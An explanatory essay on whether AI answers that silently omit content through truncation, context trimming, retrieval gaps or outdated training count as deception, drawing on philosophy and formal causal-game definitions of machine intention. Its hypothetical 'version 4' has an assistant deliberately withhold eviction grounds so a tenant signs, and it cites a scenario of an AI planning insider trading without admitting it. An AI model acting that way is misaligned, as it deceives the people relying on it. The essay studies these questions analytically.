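# Whether unintended AI omissions can count as deception

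## How AI answers come to leave things out without anyone choosing it

Large language models, the kind of AI system behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, can generate answers that are accurate in every sentence but lack something the reader needed. Often this happens because the answer hit a length limit, the model received only part of a source document, or the model never learned the missing fact. A reader who takes such an answer as complete ends up with a false belief, even though no person or process in the system aimed at that belief. People disagree about whether the answer has then deceived the reader, largely because they disagree about what the word "deceive" requires.

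An *unintended omission* is relevant content missing from an AI answer when nothing in the system left it out in order to affect the reader. People do choose length limits and search settings, mostly to save money or time, and those choices determine how much text gets through. But nobody makes them with a particular reader's beliefs in mind. Below, to *mislead* means to cause a false belief, whether or not anyone meant to.

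### The lease example

Suppose a tenant about to sign a lease asks an AI assistant for every ground on which the landlord can end the tenancy. There are twelve, but the assistant lists nine. All nine are correct, and nothing in the answer indicates that any are missing, so the tenant concludes that there are only nine.

Four different histories could lie behind this one text:

1. In version 1, the answer hit its length limit, and the limit fell exactly after item nine.
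2. In version 2, the assistant worked from a document, and the pages with the last three grounds never reached the model.
3. In version 3, the last three grounds come from a law that the legislature passed after the model's training.
4. In version 4, the model had all twelve grounds and held three back so that the tenant would sign.

Versions 1 to 3 are unintended omissions. Version 4 is there for contrast, and almost anyone would call it deception. But the tenant sees the same words and makes the same mistake in all four.

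### Truncation: the answer that stops early

A language model produces an answer one *token* at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The software selects one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. This loop ends when the model generates a special marker for the end of its turn, or when the software halts it, typically because the number of tokens has reached a maximum. Developers call the second kind of ending *truncation*, a word they also use for cutting an input to length. In version 1, the loop stopped before the model generated items ten to twelve, so the software did not withhold any finished text.

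The limit that cuts an answer short is rarely the model's own maximum. Anthropic's *Models overview* gives an output ceiling of 128,000 tokens for all the company's current models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. That is about 320 pages at the rate given in Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*, where 200,000 tokens make about 500 pages, and far more than any list of eviction grounds would need. But a developer who builds an application on the model also sets a limit in each request, which can be much lower. Much of the sample code in Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, a guide for such developers, sets it at 1,024 tokens, or two to three pages. Many current models also generate reasoning before the answer, and according to Anthropic's *Context windows*, that reasoning counts against the same limit, so a hard question can leave less room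 for the reply.

When the loop ends, the provider reports the reason in a field separate from the text of the answer. Anthropic calls this field "stop_reason". The value "end_turn" means the model finished naturally, and "max_tokens" means it reached the developer's token limit. Google Cloud's *Class FinishReason (1.153.1)* also distinguishes STOP from MAX_TOKENS. In OpenAI's *Get a model response*, the field is "incomplete_details", and it can give the reason as "max_output_tokens" or "content_filter". An omission caused by the content filter is different, because someone built the filter to keep certain content out.

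This stop flag goes to the application, and the reader sees it only if the developer arranges for that. Anthropic classes a truncated answer as a successful response, unlike a server failure, so a program that ignores the flag will run without any error and display nine grounds. The company tells developers to check the flag every time and to add a notice to a truncated answer saying that it is incomplete. Its documentation also includes a program that asks the model to continue where it left off, with up to three attempts in all. If the third attempt also hits the limit, the program returns the joined text with no notice.

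The flag is not perfectly reliable either. Google's STOP covers both natural endings and *stop sequences*, strings of characters at which the developer has told the software to halt. An answer that halts early because it happened to contain such a string gets the same label as a finished one. In a September 2025 forum post, *Empty incomplete_details from GPT-5 with max_output_tokens*, a developer reported capping an answer from OpenAI's GPT-5 at 200 tokens and receiving an incomplete text with the status "complete" and an empty details field. One post cannot show how common this was, or whether it still happens.

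Readers can usually tell that an answer was truncated because it stops mid-sentence. Version 1 requires the cut to fall between two list items, which takes some bad luck, though it can happen after any item.

### Context limits: the text that never arrived

The *context window* is the maximum amount of text a language model can take into account at one time. The developer's instructions, the conversation so far, any documents, and the answer being written must all fit in it. Anthropic compares it to working memory, as distinct from what the model learned in training. Anthropic's current models have windows of one million tokens, or roughly 2,500 pages, so a tenancy statute would normally fit easily.

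If the input to one of Anthropic's models is too long for the context window, the request fails with the message "prompt is too long" and no text is silently dropped. Silent losses happen at an earlier step, when the software that prepares the input trims it to avoid that failure or reduce the cost.

The simplest kind of trimming is to cut the document. OpenAI's *Optimizing File Uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise* describes a system that puts the first 110,000 tokens of a long document into the model's context window and the rest only into a search index. These figures are for older models with a 128,000-token window and may well have changed, but the design shows that a system can accept a file without giving the model all of it. ChatGPT now accepts text files of up to two million tokens, according to OpenAI's *Uploading files and audio to ChatGPT*. Web pages can also lose their endings. Anthropic's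 *Web fetch tool* describes a tool that retrieves web pages for a model and cuts off any text beyond a limit the developer can set. The guide's sample limit is 100,000 tokens, and it estimates a typical research paper in PDF form at 125,000, so under that limit the model would not receive the last fifth of the paper.

Copilot, the Microsoft assistant built into Word, uses only the beginning of a document for some tasks and ignores the rest, according to Microsoft's *How reference and document lengths affect Copilot responses*, updated in April 2026. Dennis (2026), in *Copilot in Word*, a thread on Microsoft's support forum, described asking Copilot to read an entire document of about 65,000 words. Copilot answered without mentioning a problem, and Dennis worked out from the response that part of the document was missing. When Dennis asked, Copilot replied that Word had cut the text to meet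 a size limit. A chatbot's account of its own workings is weak evidence, but a Microsoft moderator confirmed in the thread that the published size limits were a guideline and did not guarantee that Word would send the whole document. Dennis then opened the same document in Copilot's web version, which found a passage near the end, so the web version had given the model text that Word had left out.

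*Retrieval* is a more selective way to stay within a limit. The software searches the document and gives the model only the passages that seem relevant. To do this, it splits the document into chunks, scores each chunk for how similar its meaning is to the question, and passes on those with the highest scores. In OpenAI's *Vector Stores*, each chunk is 800 tokens by default, and neighbouring chunks share 400. The search returns ten results by default and fifty at most, and a developer can set a minimum score, at the risk of excluding useful chunks. Ten chunks of 800 tokens come to 8,000 tokens, or about 20 pages. If nine of the landlord's grounds are together under a heading about ending a tenancy, and the other three are in a chapter on redevelopment and use different words, the search can easily return the nine and miss the three.

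Information can be lost before the search begins, when documents are split into chunks. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) found that smaller chunks destroyed more answers at this stage, for instance by separating a sentence from the context that gave it its meaning. The search then placed the passage holding the answer among the top two results for 72.6% of questions and among the top five for 83.4%. So even with five passages, about one question in six went to the model without the text that answered it. Developers cannot fix this simply by retrieving more passages, because answer quality peaked at three and then declined as the extra text made the model's task harder. OpenAI notes that retrieving fewer results also saves tokens and time, but may lower the quality of the answer.

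Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, measured how retrieval affects the completeness of answers. They took 200 medical questions, broke expert answers down into 1,924 facts that an adequate answer must contain, and had eighteen medical experts check what the search found and what the models wrote. The top sixteen passages covered only 40.7% of the essential facts. Of the facts the search missed, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, included 46.7% when it answered from its training alone, but only 39.4% when it also had the retrieved passages. For GPT-4o, the figure fell from 58.1% to 56.4%. This suggests that the models left out some facts they would otherwise have mentioned, because the passages lacked them. Both models are old, and newer ones may behave differently. Still, the finding complicates version 2, since a document with missing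 pages may do more harm than no document at all.

The tenant's question is especially likely to get an incomplete answer. Microsoft observes that a question on one specific topic usually works even when the document is long, whereas a summary needs the whole text. A request for *every* ground is closer to a summary. OpenAI makes much the same point in its guide to file uploads, which advises someone who needs every state's human resources policies to ask about one state at a time.

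Long conversations lose text too. Some chat interfaces drop the oldest messages as new ones come in, which Anthropic describes as "first in, first out". Another method, *compaction*, replaces the earlier part of a conversation with an automatic summary so the conversation can continue past the context window. If the tenant pasted in the statute at the start and asked about eviction much later, the model may have only a few lines about the statute to work from. A summary has to be shorter than the text it replaces, and the software may write it before the user asks a question that needs every item in the original.

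There is also a borderline case, in which the model receives the text but doesn't use it. Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall decline as the context window fills up, which developers call *context rot*. Microsoft adds that models tend to favour the beginning and end of a file over its middle. An answer can therefore omit a ground on page 140 of 300 even though the model received every page.

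### Knowledge gaps: the fact the model never learned

Developers train a model by adjusting its internal numbers to fit a large body of text collected up to some date. After that, the model gets no new information unless someone supplies it with the question. A *knowledge gap* is a fact the model never learned, most often because the fact is too recent. Kim and colleagues cite an evaluation in which language models did poorly on questions about newly approved drugs.

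Developers publish their models' knowledge cutoffs. Claude Opus 5 has a cutoff of May 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5*. The company released it on July 24, 2026 and does not plan to retire it before July 24, 2027. The model therefore had no information about a law passed in June 2026 when it was released, and will still have none a year later. The gap between cutoff and release can be longer. Anthropic released an older model in November 2025 and lists its knowledge as reliable only to May of that year.

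A second reason for gaps is that a model can fail to produce a fact when asked, even though the fact was in its training data. Anthropic's *Models overview*, in an edition from late 2025, gives two dates for each model. The *training data cutoff* is where the data end, and the *reliable knowledge cutoff* is the date up to which the model's knowledge is most extensive and dependable. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the first was July 2025 and the second January 2025, so the model's knowledge of the six months in between was weaker even though it had training data from them. This is probably because people go on writing about an event for years, and little had been written about the latest events when the data were collected. Knowledge should also be weaker for old facts that few people ever wrote about, such as a town's own rules on short lets.

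Web search only partly closes this gap. A model with a search tool can find the new law, but its answer then depends on which pages the tool returns and how much of their text it passes to the model, so version 3 becomes version 2. The model also has to run the search, and a list of nine grounds that was complete and correct when the training data ended gives little sign that anything needs looking up.

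### Missing content and missing notice

In each version of the lease example, the answer leaves out three grounds (the *missing content*) and any warning that the list might be incomplete (the *missing notice*). The tenant falsely believes the list is complete because the notice is missing. If the answer had ended with a line such as "this list may not be complete", the tenant would still lack three grounds but would have a reason to look for them.

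Someone who asks for every ground and receives a list will assume the list is complete, because a cooperative person who had only part of the answer would say so. Nothing in the text suggests otherwise, since nine numbered items ending in a full stop look just like a finished list.

The two gaps also require different fixes. Supplying the missing content may require a larger budget, a better search or a newer model. A notice takes only one line, but some part of the system must have the information to trigger it, and the versions differ in this respect. In version 1 the application has that information in the stop flag, but the model has already stopped and can add nothing. In version 2 the software that trimmed the document could record the cut and report it to the model or directly to the reader. Without such a signal the model has only the text to go by, and experiments are needed to establish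 how well models notice missing text. In version 3 no component has a record of the new law, but the cutoff date is public, so a general caution about recent legislation is always possible unless training has discouraged models from giving one. In version 4 the model had the grounds for a notice but left out both the grounds and the notice.

*Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) sorts the mistakes of systems that rely on retrieval. Its "incomplete answer" category covers answers that are correct and drawn from the documents but lack critical details, as the lease answer in version 2 does. Sometimes an answer goes further and denies that anything is missing. The paper gives an example in another category, for cases where the system should have declined to answer. A user asks how much money a company raised in December 2018, the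 retrieved text covers 2018 but doesn't mention fundraising, and the system answers that the company raised no funds. The equivalent for the tenant would be a tenth line stating that the landlord has no other grounds. That line would be false, so the case would be much easier to judge than the actual lease answer, which contains no false statement.

### The question and four answers to it

Version 4 shows that the same words can be part of a deception, so the wording alone cannot settle whether the answers in versions 1 to 3 deceive. There are four competing views on whether an answer deceives when an unintended omission misleads a reader.

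- On the *intentional definition*, deceiving requires an intention to cause or sustain a false belief.
- On the *functional definition*, no intention is necessary, and behaviour deceives if misleading benefits the sender or is what the behaviour was selected to do.
- On the *effect-based definition*, a statement or omission deceives if it moves the reader's beliefs the wrong way, whatever caused it.
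- On the fourth view, the fault in such an answer is carelessness, a failure to take due care that the reader is not misled, and calling it deception mistakes one kind of wrong for another.

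## The view that deceiving requires an intention to mislead

Most philosophers who write about deception think it has to be intentional. Cohen's *Manipulation and Deception* (2017) attributes this view to "the vast majority of thinkers." James Edwin Mahon's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), gives the traditional definition, on which to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false.

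On this definition, deceiving doesn't require saying anything false. Wearing a police uniform can deceive, and so can silence or a carefully chosen truth. The lease answer can therefore still be deceptive even though all nine grounds are correct. But deceiving requires success, so if the tenant in version 4 sees through the list, the assistant has only attempted to deceive.

### Deceiving by accident

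The Oxford English Dictionary defines deceiving as "To cause to believe what is false", which requires no intention. Mahon objects that this is too broad, since a white object that looks red in a certain light would then deceive anyone who took it for red. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also gives two cases involving people. In the first, Steffi believes that there is a talk on Friday about the philosopher David Lewis and the Christians. She tells Paul that there is a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", and Paul concludes that it is about C. S. Lewis. In the second, Steffi wrongly believes that there is no philosophy talk on Friday and tells Paul so, and he believes her. By the dictionary's definition she deceives Paul both times, inadvertently in the first case and mistakenly in the second.

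The Lewis case is a human example of an unintended omission. Everything Steffi said was true, but Paul formed a false belief because she left out a first name.

Philosophers disagree about whether people can deceive inadvertently or by mistake. Mahon lists Demos, Fuller, Adler, Gert, and Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan as holding that they can. Linsky, van Horne, Faulkner, Annette Barnes, Thomas Carson and Jennifer Saul deny it.

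The deniers' best argument is that a definition of deception that doesn't require an intention would also cover ordinary mistakes. If Steffi deceives Paul about the Friday talk, then a doctor deceives her patients when she passes on advice that later research overturns, and a passer-by deceives a stranger when he gives directions from an old map. The requirement that a definition exclude such mistakes is the *error condition*, and requiring an intention is the most direct way to meet it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* gives a similar reason for modelling self-deception on intentional deception, namely that this helps to distinguish it from mere error. But the argument has little force against someone who accepts that Steffi deceived Paul without meaning to.

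Requiring an intention to mislead also helps to explain why accusing someone of deception implies blame. According to van Fraassen (1985), in *The Peculiar Effects of Love and Desire*, saying that someone deceived another person implies that they are culpable for causing a false opinion. People can admit that they said something false but deny that they deceived anyone, much as a defendant can admit a killing but deny murder. An intention to mislead would account for that difference. But people also blame careless informants, so the argument shows only that deceiving requires some kind of fault, not that the fault must be an intention.

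Finally, English already has the word "mislead" for the wider category. In *Lying, deception, and related concepts*, Carson defines deception roughly as intentionally causing false beliefs, and separates it from misleading. An earlier book by Carson used "mislead" for causing false beliefs with or without an intention. On this usage, Steffi misled Paul but did not deceive him. The distinction is convenient, but an opponent could draw the same line by calling the narrower category "deliberate deception".

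### How leaving something out can deceive

The traditional definition speaks of *causing* a false belief, and someone who merely fails to mention a fact may not seem to cause anything. Chisholm and Feehan dealt with this in 1977 by dividing deception in two ways. Deception *by commission* brings about the victim's state of mind, while deception *by omission* allows it to come about. *Positive* deception leaves the victim with a false belief, and *negative* deception leaves the victim without a true one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has examples of all four combinations:

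| | By commission | By omission |
|---|---|---|
| **Positive** | Writing a book of supposed proof that there are vampires in England, which convinces a reader | Letting someone believe a news story that a chief executive resigned for health reasons, when one knows the company forced the resignation |
| **Negative** | Hiding the part of the newspaper that reports a distant earthquake | Letting someone go on not knowing about the earthquake |

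Positive deception also includes maintaining a false belief, as parents do when they don't correct a child's belief in Santa Claus. This would cover a tenant who had already heard from a friend that there were nine grounds and took the assistant's list as confirmation. Negative deception includes making someone lose a true belief, for instance by distracting a forgetful person at the right moment.

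Chisholm and Feehan did not require an intention for any of these, but a defender of the intentional definition can add that requirement to each. Deceiving then means intentionally causing the victim's state of mind or intentionally allowing it. Version 4 of the lease example combines causing and allowing, since the assistant writes a list that gives an impression and leaves out the warning that would have corrected it.

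Mahon rejects the negative half of the scheme. Someone who doesn't know the capital of Estonia is ignorant, while someone who thinks it is Riga is mistaken, and Mahon holds that only the mistaken person can be deceived. In the film *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, a company erases its clients' memories of past relationships. On Mahon's view, the company makes its clients ignorant but does not thereby deceive them. Fallis (2020) gives a separate account of such acts in *Shedding Light on Keeping People in the Dark*, where keeping someone in the dark about a fact means intentionally causing them not to have a true belief about it.

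If Mahon is right, an assistant that deliberately withholds three grounds deceives the tenant only if the tenant acquires a false belief.

### Why the tenant is mistaken and not just ignorant

The tenant does acquire a false belief, and the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation explains why. Grice held that people in a normal conversation follow certain maxims and expect others to do the same. The first maxim of Quantity is to make one's contribution as informative as the exchange requires. Listeners rely on it to draw conclusions from what a speaker leaves out. *Children’s and Adults’ Sensitivity to Gricean Maxims* illustrates this with Bruno, who has drawn a dog and a cat but tells the blindfolded Elm only that he drew a dog. Elm, who did not know what was in the picture, assumes that Bruno is being cooperative and wrongly concludes that he drew only a dog.

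The tenant reasons about the list of nine in the same way. If the tenant had asked for one example of a ground and received one, the answer would have omitted eleven grounds without giving a false impression. The false belief comes from the lack of notice that the list is incomplete. On Mahon's view, then, an assistant that wrote "here are nine of the grounds" and deliberately withheld the rest would be keeping a secret without deceiving anyone.

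In *Secrets vs. Lies*, Mahon also describes *reticence*, an entirely innocent kind of silence. For example, a passenger chatting with a stranger on a plane doesn't mention their breakfast, salary or tumour. This misleads nobody, because both people know what strangers usually tell each other and the information isn't relevant to the conversation. But when a speaker withholds something to make the listener believe a falsehood, Mahon calls it attempted deception. The assistant's omission in version 4 was not reticence, because the tenant had asked for exactly the information it withheld.

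Dynel (2020), in *To Say the Least*, analyses deceptive withholding in Grice's terms. The speaker violates the first maxim of Quantity by giving less information than the exchange calls for, and the hearer infers a further meaning from what the speaker did give. That inferred meaning is covertly untruthful, meaning that it violates Grice's maxim against saying what one believes to be false. In version 4 the inferred meaning is "these are all the grounds", and the assistant has information showing that this is false. In versions 2 and 3 the answer is also too short and the tenant draws the same inference, but neither party believes there are more than nine grounds. In version 1 the model may have had all twelve, but the software stopped it before it could supply the rest, so it was not concealing them.

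Cohen's standard is stricter than most. To deceive someone is to convince them of a falsehood, not merely to cause a false belief. A drug company that makes its tranquillisers blue, because people associate blue with calm, may lead buyers to overestimate them. Cohen calls this manipulation, not deception, because a colour communicates nothing that could be true or false. But Cohen counts a literally true statement as communicating a falsehood if competent hearers would ordinarily take a false meaning from it, and they would ordinarily take an incomplete list of grounds to mean "these are all the grounds". So even by this standard, versions 1 to 3 lack only the intention.

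Mahon's own definition adds that the deceiver must produce evidence on which the victim relies, so implanting a belief by brain surgery would not count. Mahon later became less sure of that, but this doesn't affect the tenant's case, because the tenant reasons from a list.

### The speaker with no belief either way

The traditional definition requires the deceiver to know or believe that the victim's belief is false. Van Fraassen gives a counterexample in which a speaker persuades someone that a dangerous bridge is safe. The speaker benefits if the other person believes this, but doesn't know the bridge is dangerous and has no evidence that it is probably unsafe. Van Fraassen regards this as certainly deception.

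The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells a similar case from Barnes. A shy rabbit lives in Evelyn's garden. Alyce puts a fake rabbit there to make sure that Evelyn will believe she is seeing a rabbit, whichever one she sees. Evelyn sees the fake and phones Alyce to say she has seen a rabbit. Alyce can't tell which one Evelyn saw, so she doesn't know that Evelyn is mistaken. Still, it seems natural to say that Alyce has deceived her.

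Carson amends the definition to fit such cases, so that one person deceives another by intentionally causing them to believe something that is false and that the deceiver *does not believe to be true*. The deceiver no longer needs to believe it is false. Mahon is not convinced by the objection and keeps the stricter requirement.

The amendment matters for AI because a model may have no view on whether its list is complete. In version 2 it received some pages of a document, and those pages may not show how many grounds the whole document contains. If the model has no belief either way, it meets Carson's weaker condition about belief. But a printed leaflet also meets that condition, since it has no beliefs. Whether the omission counts as deception therefore depends almost entirely on the other half of Carson's definition, which still requires the deceiver to cause the false belief intentionally.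 Van Fraassen's speaker chose words to convince the listener that the bridge was safe, and would have failed if the listener had stayed unsure. In version 2 the software passed on part of a document and the model listed the grounds it found there, and neither step depended on what the tenant would conclude about the rest.

The case would be closer to the bridge example if the answer ended with "This is the complete list" and the model had no grounds for saying so. People who assert something normally want their listeners to believe it. Suppose a clerk tells a customer "that's all of them" without looking, because the clerk wants the customer to believe it and leave. If the statement turns out to be false, the clerk has deceived the customer by Carson's definition, despite having had no idea whether it was true. The same would apply to a model that generated the sentence in order to convince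 the reader. If the model generated it only because lists in its training data often end that way, the claim would be just as baseless, but it would not have been produced to make the reader believe it. A reader can't tell from the text of the answer which of these happened.

A confident answer can also mislead people about the evidence behind it. Carson discusses a speaker who believes a claim but knows of serious reasons to doubt it, and asserts it on a solemn occasion. The speaker intends the audience to think that the evidence is strong and unambiguous. In *Lying and Deception*, a review of Carson's 2010 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Mahon agrees that this speaker is trying to deceive the audience about the evidence. By the same reasoning, someone who designed an assistant to make unchecked lists look checked could deceive readers even when a list happened to be complete,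 but only if the designer wanted readers to believe it had been checked.

### Meaning to answer and meaning to mislead

An intention to do something does not extend to everything that results from doing it. In the lease example, the developer built the assistant to answer questions, and the assistant's answer caused the false belief. This does not show that anything in the system meant to cause that belief.

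Carson's example is a witness to a murder who falsely testifies that he did not see the defendant commit it, because he fears that the defendant will kill him. He needs to give the testimony to save his life, but he doesn't need the jury to believe it. Carson concludes that the witness doesn't intend to deceive anyone and that any deception is an unintended "side effect". Mahon questions how the witness can vouch for a statement, and so invite the jury to believe it, without intending them to believe it. In a simpler case from Cohen, Paul sets out to make Mary like him and succeeds, and in the process she forms some false beliefs that he did not plan. Paul has manipulated Mary, but Cohen says that he has not deceived her about those things.

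These examples suggest asking whether the plan would still have worked if nobody had formed the false belief. Paul's would have, as long as Mary still liked him. A developer who sets a low token limit to save money saves the same amount whether or not the tenant realises the list is incomplete. A model that generates nine grounds from nine pages has answered as well as it could from those pages, whatever the tenant infers. But in version 4, the assistant withheld three grounds so that the tenant would sign, and that plan works only if the tenant doesn't suspect they exist.

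The test gives a less comfortable result for a developer who knows that an omission will mislead some users. *When intents to educate can misinform* proposes two conditions for *inadvertent paltering*, which is misleading people with true statements by accident. The speaker must have no desire to deceive and must be unaware of communicating in a misleading way. A developer might meet only the first condition. Anthropic's documentation tells developers to add a notice to truncated answers, and a developer could read that advice, understand that some users will otherwise take partial lists for complete ones, and leave the notice out to save an afternoon's work. This developer does not need anyone to be misled, so on Carson's treatment of side effects there is no intention to deceive. But the developer knowingly allows it, and the version of the definition that covers omissions includes *intentionally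 allowing* a false belief. The developer deceives those users if "intentionally" there means only "knowingly", but not if it means "in order that they be misled". The stricter reading fits the rest of the view better, since the view requires an intention in order to distinguish aiming at a false belief from merely producing one. A developer who omitted the notice to make the product look more reliable would be deceiving people on either reading, and the omission would no longer be unintended.

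An expectation of full disclosure doesn't supply the missing intention either, although Carson comes close to saying that it does. In one of his cases, a tax adviser knows of an exemption that would save a client a lot of money but doesn't mention it. Carson calls this deception because clients clearly expect advisers to tell them such things, and he says that the adviser intentionally causes the client to believe that no further saving is possible. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews questions this claim about intention, since the client's expectation may show that the adviser ought to have spoken without showing why she didn't. She might, for example, have been too embarrassed to admit an earlier oversight. The tenant asked for every ground and so has a similar expectation. But even if Carson is right, his adviser knows of the exemption, while in versions 2 and 3 no part of the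 assistant has the missing grounds.

### The verdict on the lease example

In version 1, the answer misleads the tenant but does not deceive them. If the system had any purpose, it was to produce the whole list, and the length limit prevented that. Similarly, a caller whose phone line goes dead after the ninth item has not deceived the listener, even if the listener thinks the caller had finished.

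Versions 2 and 3 resemble Steffi's mistake about the Friday talk. The model produced a list that was accurate as far as its pages or training went, and the tenant adopted its error. If the model has no beliefs, or none about completeness, it still has no aim of making the tenant believe the list is complete. Carson's amendment therefore does not change the verdict.

Version 4 is deception if a model can have intentions, an idea that formal accounts of machine intention try to make precise. The assistant had the three grounds, withheld them to get a signature, and succeeded only because the tenant believed there were nine. A tenant who complained "your assistant deceived me" would be right in one of the four versions, and would need evidence about how the system produced the answer to know which version it was.

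## How intention to deceive has been defined for machines

Under the intentional definition, version 4 of the lease example is deception only if an AI system can intend something. Several researchers have tried to define such intention without assuming that the system has a human mind.

A misleading text does not prove an intention to deceive. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a program that tosses two coins to decide what to write about its plans. The first coin determines whether it writes that it will trade on insider information, and the second whether it writes that it will admit this to the user. In a quarter of runs, the program writes that it will trade and will not admit it. That looks like a plan to deceive, but the second toss is independent of the first, and nothing selected its result for the effect on the user.

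A list can end early in the same way. Software often picks each token at random, favoring likelier ones, so it can pick the end-of-turn marker after item nine even when the model gave item ten a higher score. The stop flag would then indicate a natural ending. Shkolnikov calls treating such an output as the model's preference "selection misattribution". Shkolnikov's definition of deceit also requires an intent to mislead the recipient and to achieve an objective, though the objective may come from outside the system.

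### Structural causal games

*Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023) starts from Carson's definition of deception as intentionally causing a false belief that the deceiver does not believe to be true. It then defines belief and intention by how an agent behaves and how it would behave if circumstances changed, so the definition can be applied to software.

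A *structural causal game* is a diagram of a situation in which several agents make decisions, together with the probabilities that connect its parts. Its variables are facts about the world (chance variables), the agents' choices (decision variables), and numbers for how well each agent does (utility variables). Solid arrows run from causes to effects, and dotted arrows run to each decision from what the agent can observe when making it. A *policy* is a rule for choosing based on those observations, and each agent picks the policy that gives it the highest expected utility.

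The paper's main example is a war game between a signaller S and a target T. S is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and only S knows which. S defends or retreats, and T then attacks or holds back. T gains 1 by attacking a weak S or not attacking a strong one. S gains 2 if T doesn't attack, and separately gains 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

Suppose T attacks when S retreats and holds back when S defends. A weak S gets 1 for retreating and 2 for defending, so S defends whether it is strong or weak. T learns nothing about S's strength from seeing it defend, and does best to hold back because S is strong nine times in ten. Neither side can do better by changing only its own policy.

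### Reading belief from behaviour

In this framework, an agent believes a proposition φ if it acts as though it knew φ was true and would have acted differently had it known φ was false. Let *D* be the agent's actual decision, and let the subscripts show what it would decide if it knew φ was true or false. Then the agent believes φ if

$$D = D_{\varphi} \quad \text{and} \quad D_{\varphi} \neq D_{\neg\varphi}$$

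T holds back, as it would if it knew S was strong, and would attack if it knew S was weak. T therefore believes that S is strong, and is mistaken whenever S is weak. Because S defends whether it is strong or weak, S does not count as believing that it is strong.

Philosophers call this kind of attitude *acceptance* and distinguish it from belief. Ward and colleagues argue that acceptance is what matters when agents have reasons to influence each other's behaviour. But if acceptance replaces belief and signing is the only decision in the diagram, a tenant who would have signed as readily with twelve grounds as with nine has no belief about the number, even if the tenant would answer "nine" when asked.

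With belief and intention defined, S deceives T about φ if three conditions hold:

1. S intends to bring about T's decision.
2. T believes φ, and φ is false.
3. S does not believe φ.

The paper gives two examples of misleading that do not meet these conditions, and both have counterparts in the lease example. In the first, a submarine honestly signals the position of a minefield to another submarine, but noise garbles the message and the receiver forms a false belief. The sender wanted to influence the receiver but not to cause that false belief, so condition 1 is not met. The truncated list in version 1 is the same kind of message.

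In the second example, a tennis umpire whose view of the ball is 99% accurate wrongly calls a ball in. The umpire intends the player to believe the call but also believes it, so condition 3 fails. The same is true of versions 2 and 3 if the model behaves as though its nine grounds were the complete list and would behave differently, for instance by adding a warning, if it had information that some were missing. A model that never adds a warning, whatever information it receives about the list, has no belief about whether the list is complete. It satisfies condition 3, and whether it counts as deceptive then depends on whether it intended anything.

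### Intention as the reason for a decision

On this account, an agent intends an effect if the effect was its reason for acting, meaning that it would have done something else if the effect had already been achieved. The 2023 paper adds that the agent intends the best possible outcome of whatever it influences, an idea adapted from Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) give a counterexample to that addition in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. A recommendation algorithm picks videos to maximise the time a user spends watching. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which gives the algorithm a better result than any choice of video could. The older definition therefore implies that the algorithm intends the user to watch only in cases where the user falls asleep, which the algorithm cannot cause.

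Under their replacement definition, an agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action been guaranteed to cause the outcome too. Suppose Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. If Bob were going to get the money anyway, he would not light the fire, so he intended to get the money. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still light the fire, so its destruction was a side effect, even though he foresaw it.

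This definition covers what lawyers call *direct intent*. It leaves out side effects that the agent foresees as almost certain, which *indirect intent* would include. Under this definition, a developer who omits a truncation notice to save an afternoon's work does not intend to deceive, even if they foresee that some users will be misled. The definition does count intermediate steps as intended. A robot that acquires beans in order to make coffee intends to acquire the beans. Likewise, an assistant that misleads a tenant in order to get a signature intends the false belief.

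The formal version compares the policy π that the agent follows with an alternative π̂. The agent intentionally causes an outcome if the outcome belongs to a set *Y* for which

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{U} U\Big] \;\leq\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}\Big[\sum_{U} U_{Y_{\pi|W}}\Big]$$

and no smaller set would do. The left side is the utility the agent expects from π. The right side is what it would expect from the alternative if the outcomes in *Y* still came out as they would have under π, in a set of circumstances *W*, which must also be as small as possible. If the right side is at least as large, the agent had no reason to prefer π apart from bringing about *Y*.

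*Y* can contain several outcomes because people often act for several reasons. Alice, for example, gives to charity to help others, to look good and to get a tax deduction, and would keep her money if she could have only one of these. She also ends up on the charity's mailing list, but the requirement that *Y* be as small as possible excludes this outcome, since the other three explain her decision without it. The paper also proves that an agent never intends an outcome that would be the same whatever it did.

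### The test on the lease example

Applying the test to the lease example means holding fixed the tenant's belief that the list is complete and checking whether the system would still give the nine-item answer. Only that belief is fixed, so the tenant still needs to find out what the grounds are. No real tenant could read twelve grounds and still believe there were nine, but in the mathematical model the belief is a variable that one can set directly.

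The first case is version 4, with invented numbers. Suppose the assistant gets 10 points if the tenant signs and 1 point for a complete answer, and the tenant will sign only if they believe there are nine grounds. The short list earns 10 points and the full list earns 1. If the tenant would believe there are nine grounds whichever list they saw, the full list would earn 11, because they would sign anyway. The assistant would then have no reason to withhold anything, so the false belief was its reason for giving the short list.

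In the other versions, suppose the model gets one point for each correct ground it supplies. In version 1, the model was writing all twelve grounds and did not decide to stop at nine. It would still write all twelve if the tenant's belief were held fixed, so the belief is a side effect.

In version 2, the missing content and the missing warning need separate treatment. The model could have supplied the last three grounds only by guessing, so it did not intend their absence. But it could have added a warning. If a warning doesn't affect the score, the answer scores 9 with or without one. The two answers are then equally good without fixing the tenant's belief, so the smallest possible *Y* is empty. If a warning lowers the score by half a point because it lengthens the answer, the model still prefers to leave it out when the belief is fixed. In both cases, the false belief is a side effect.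 The same reasoning applies to version 3, with the model's training in place of the document.

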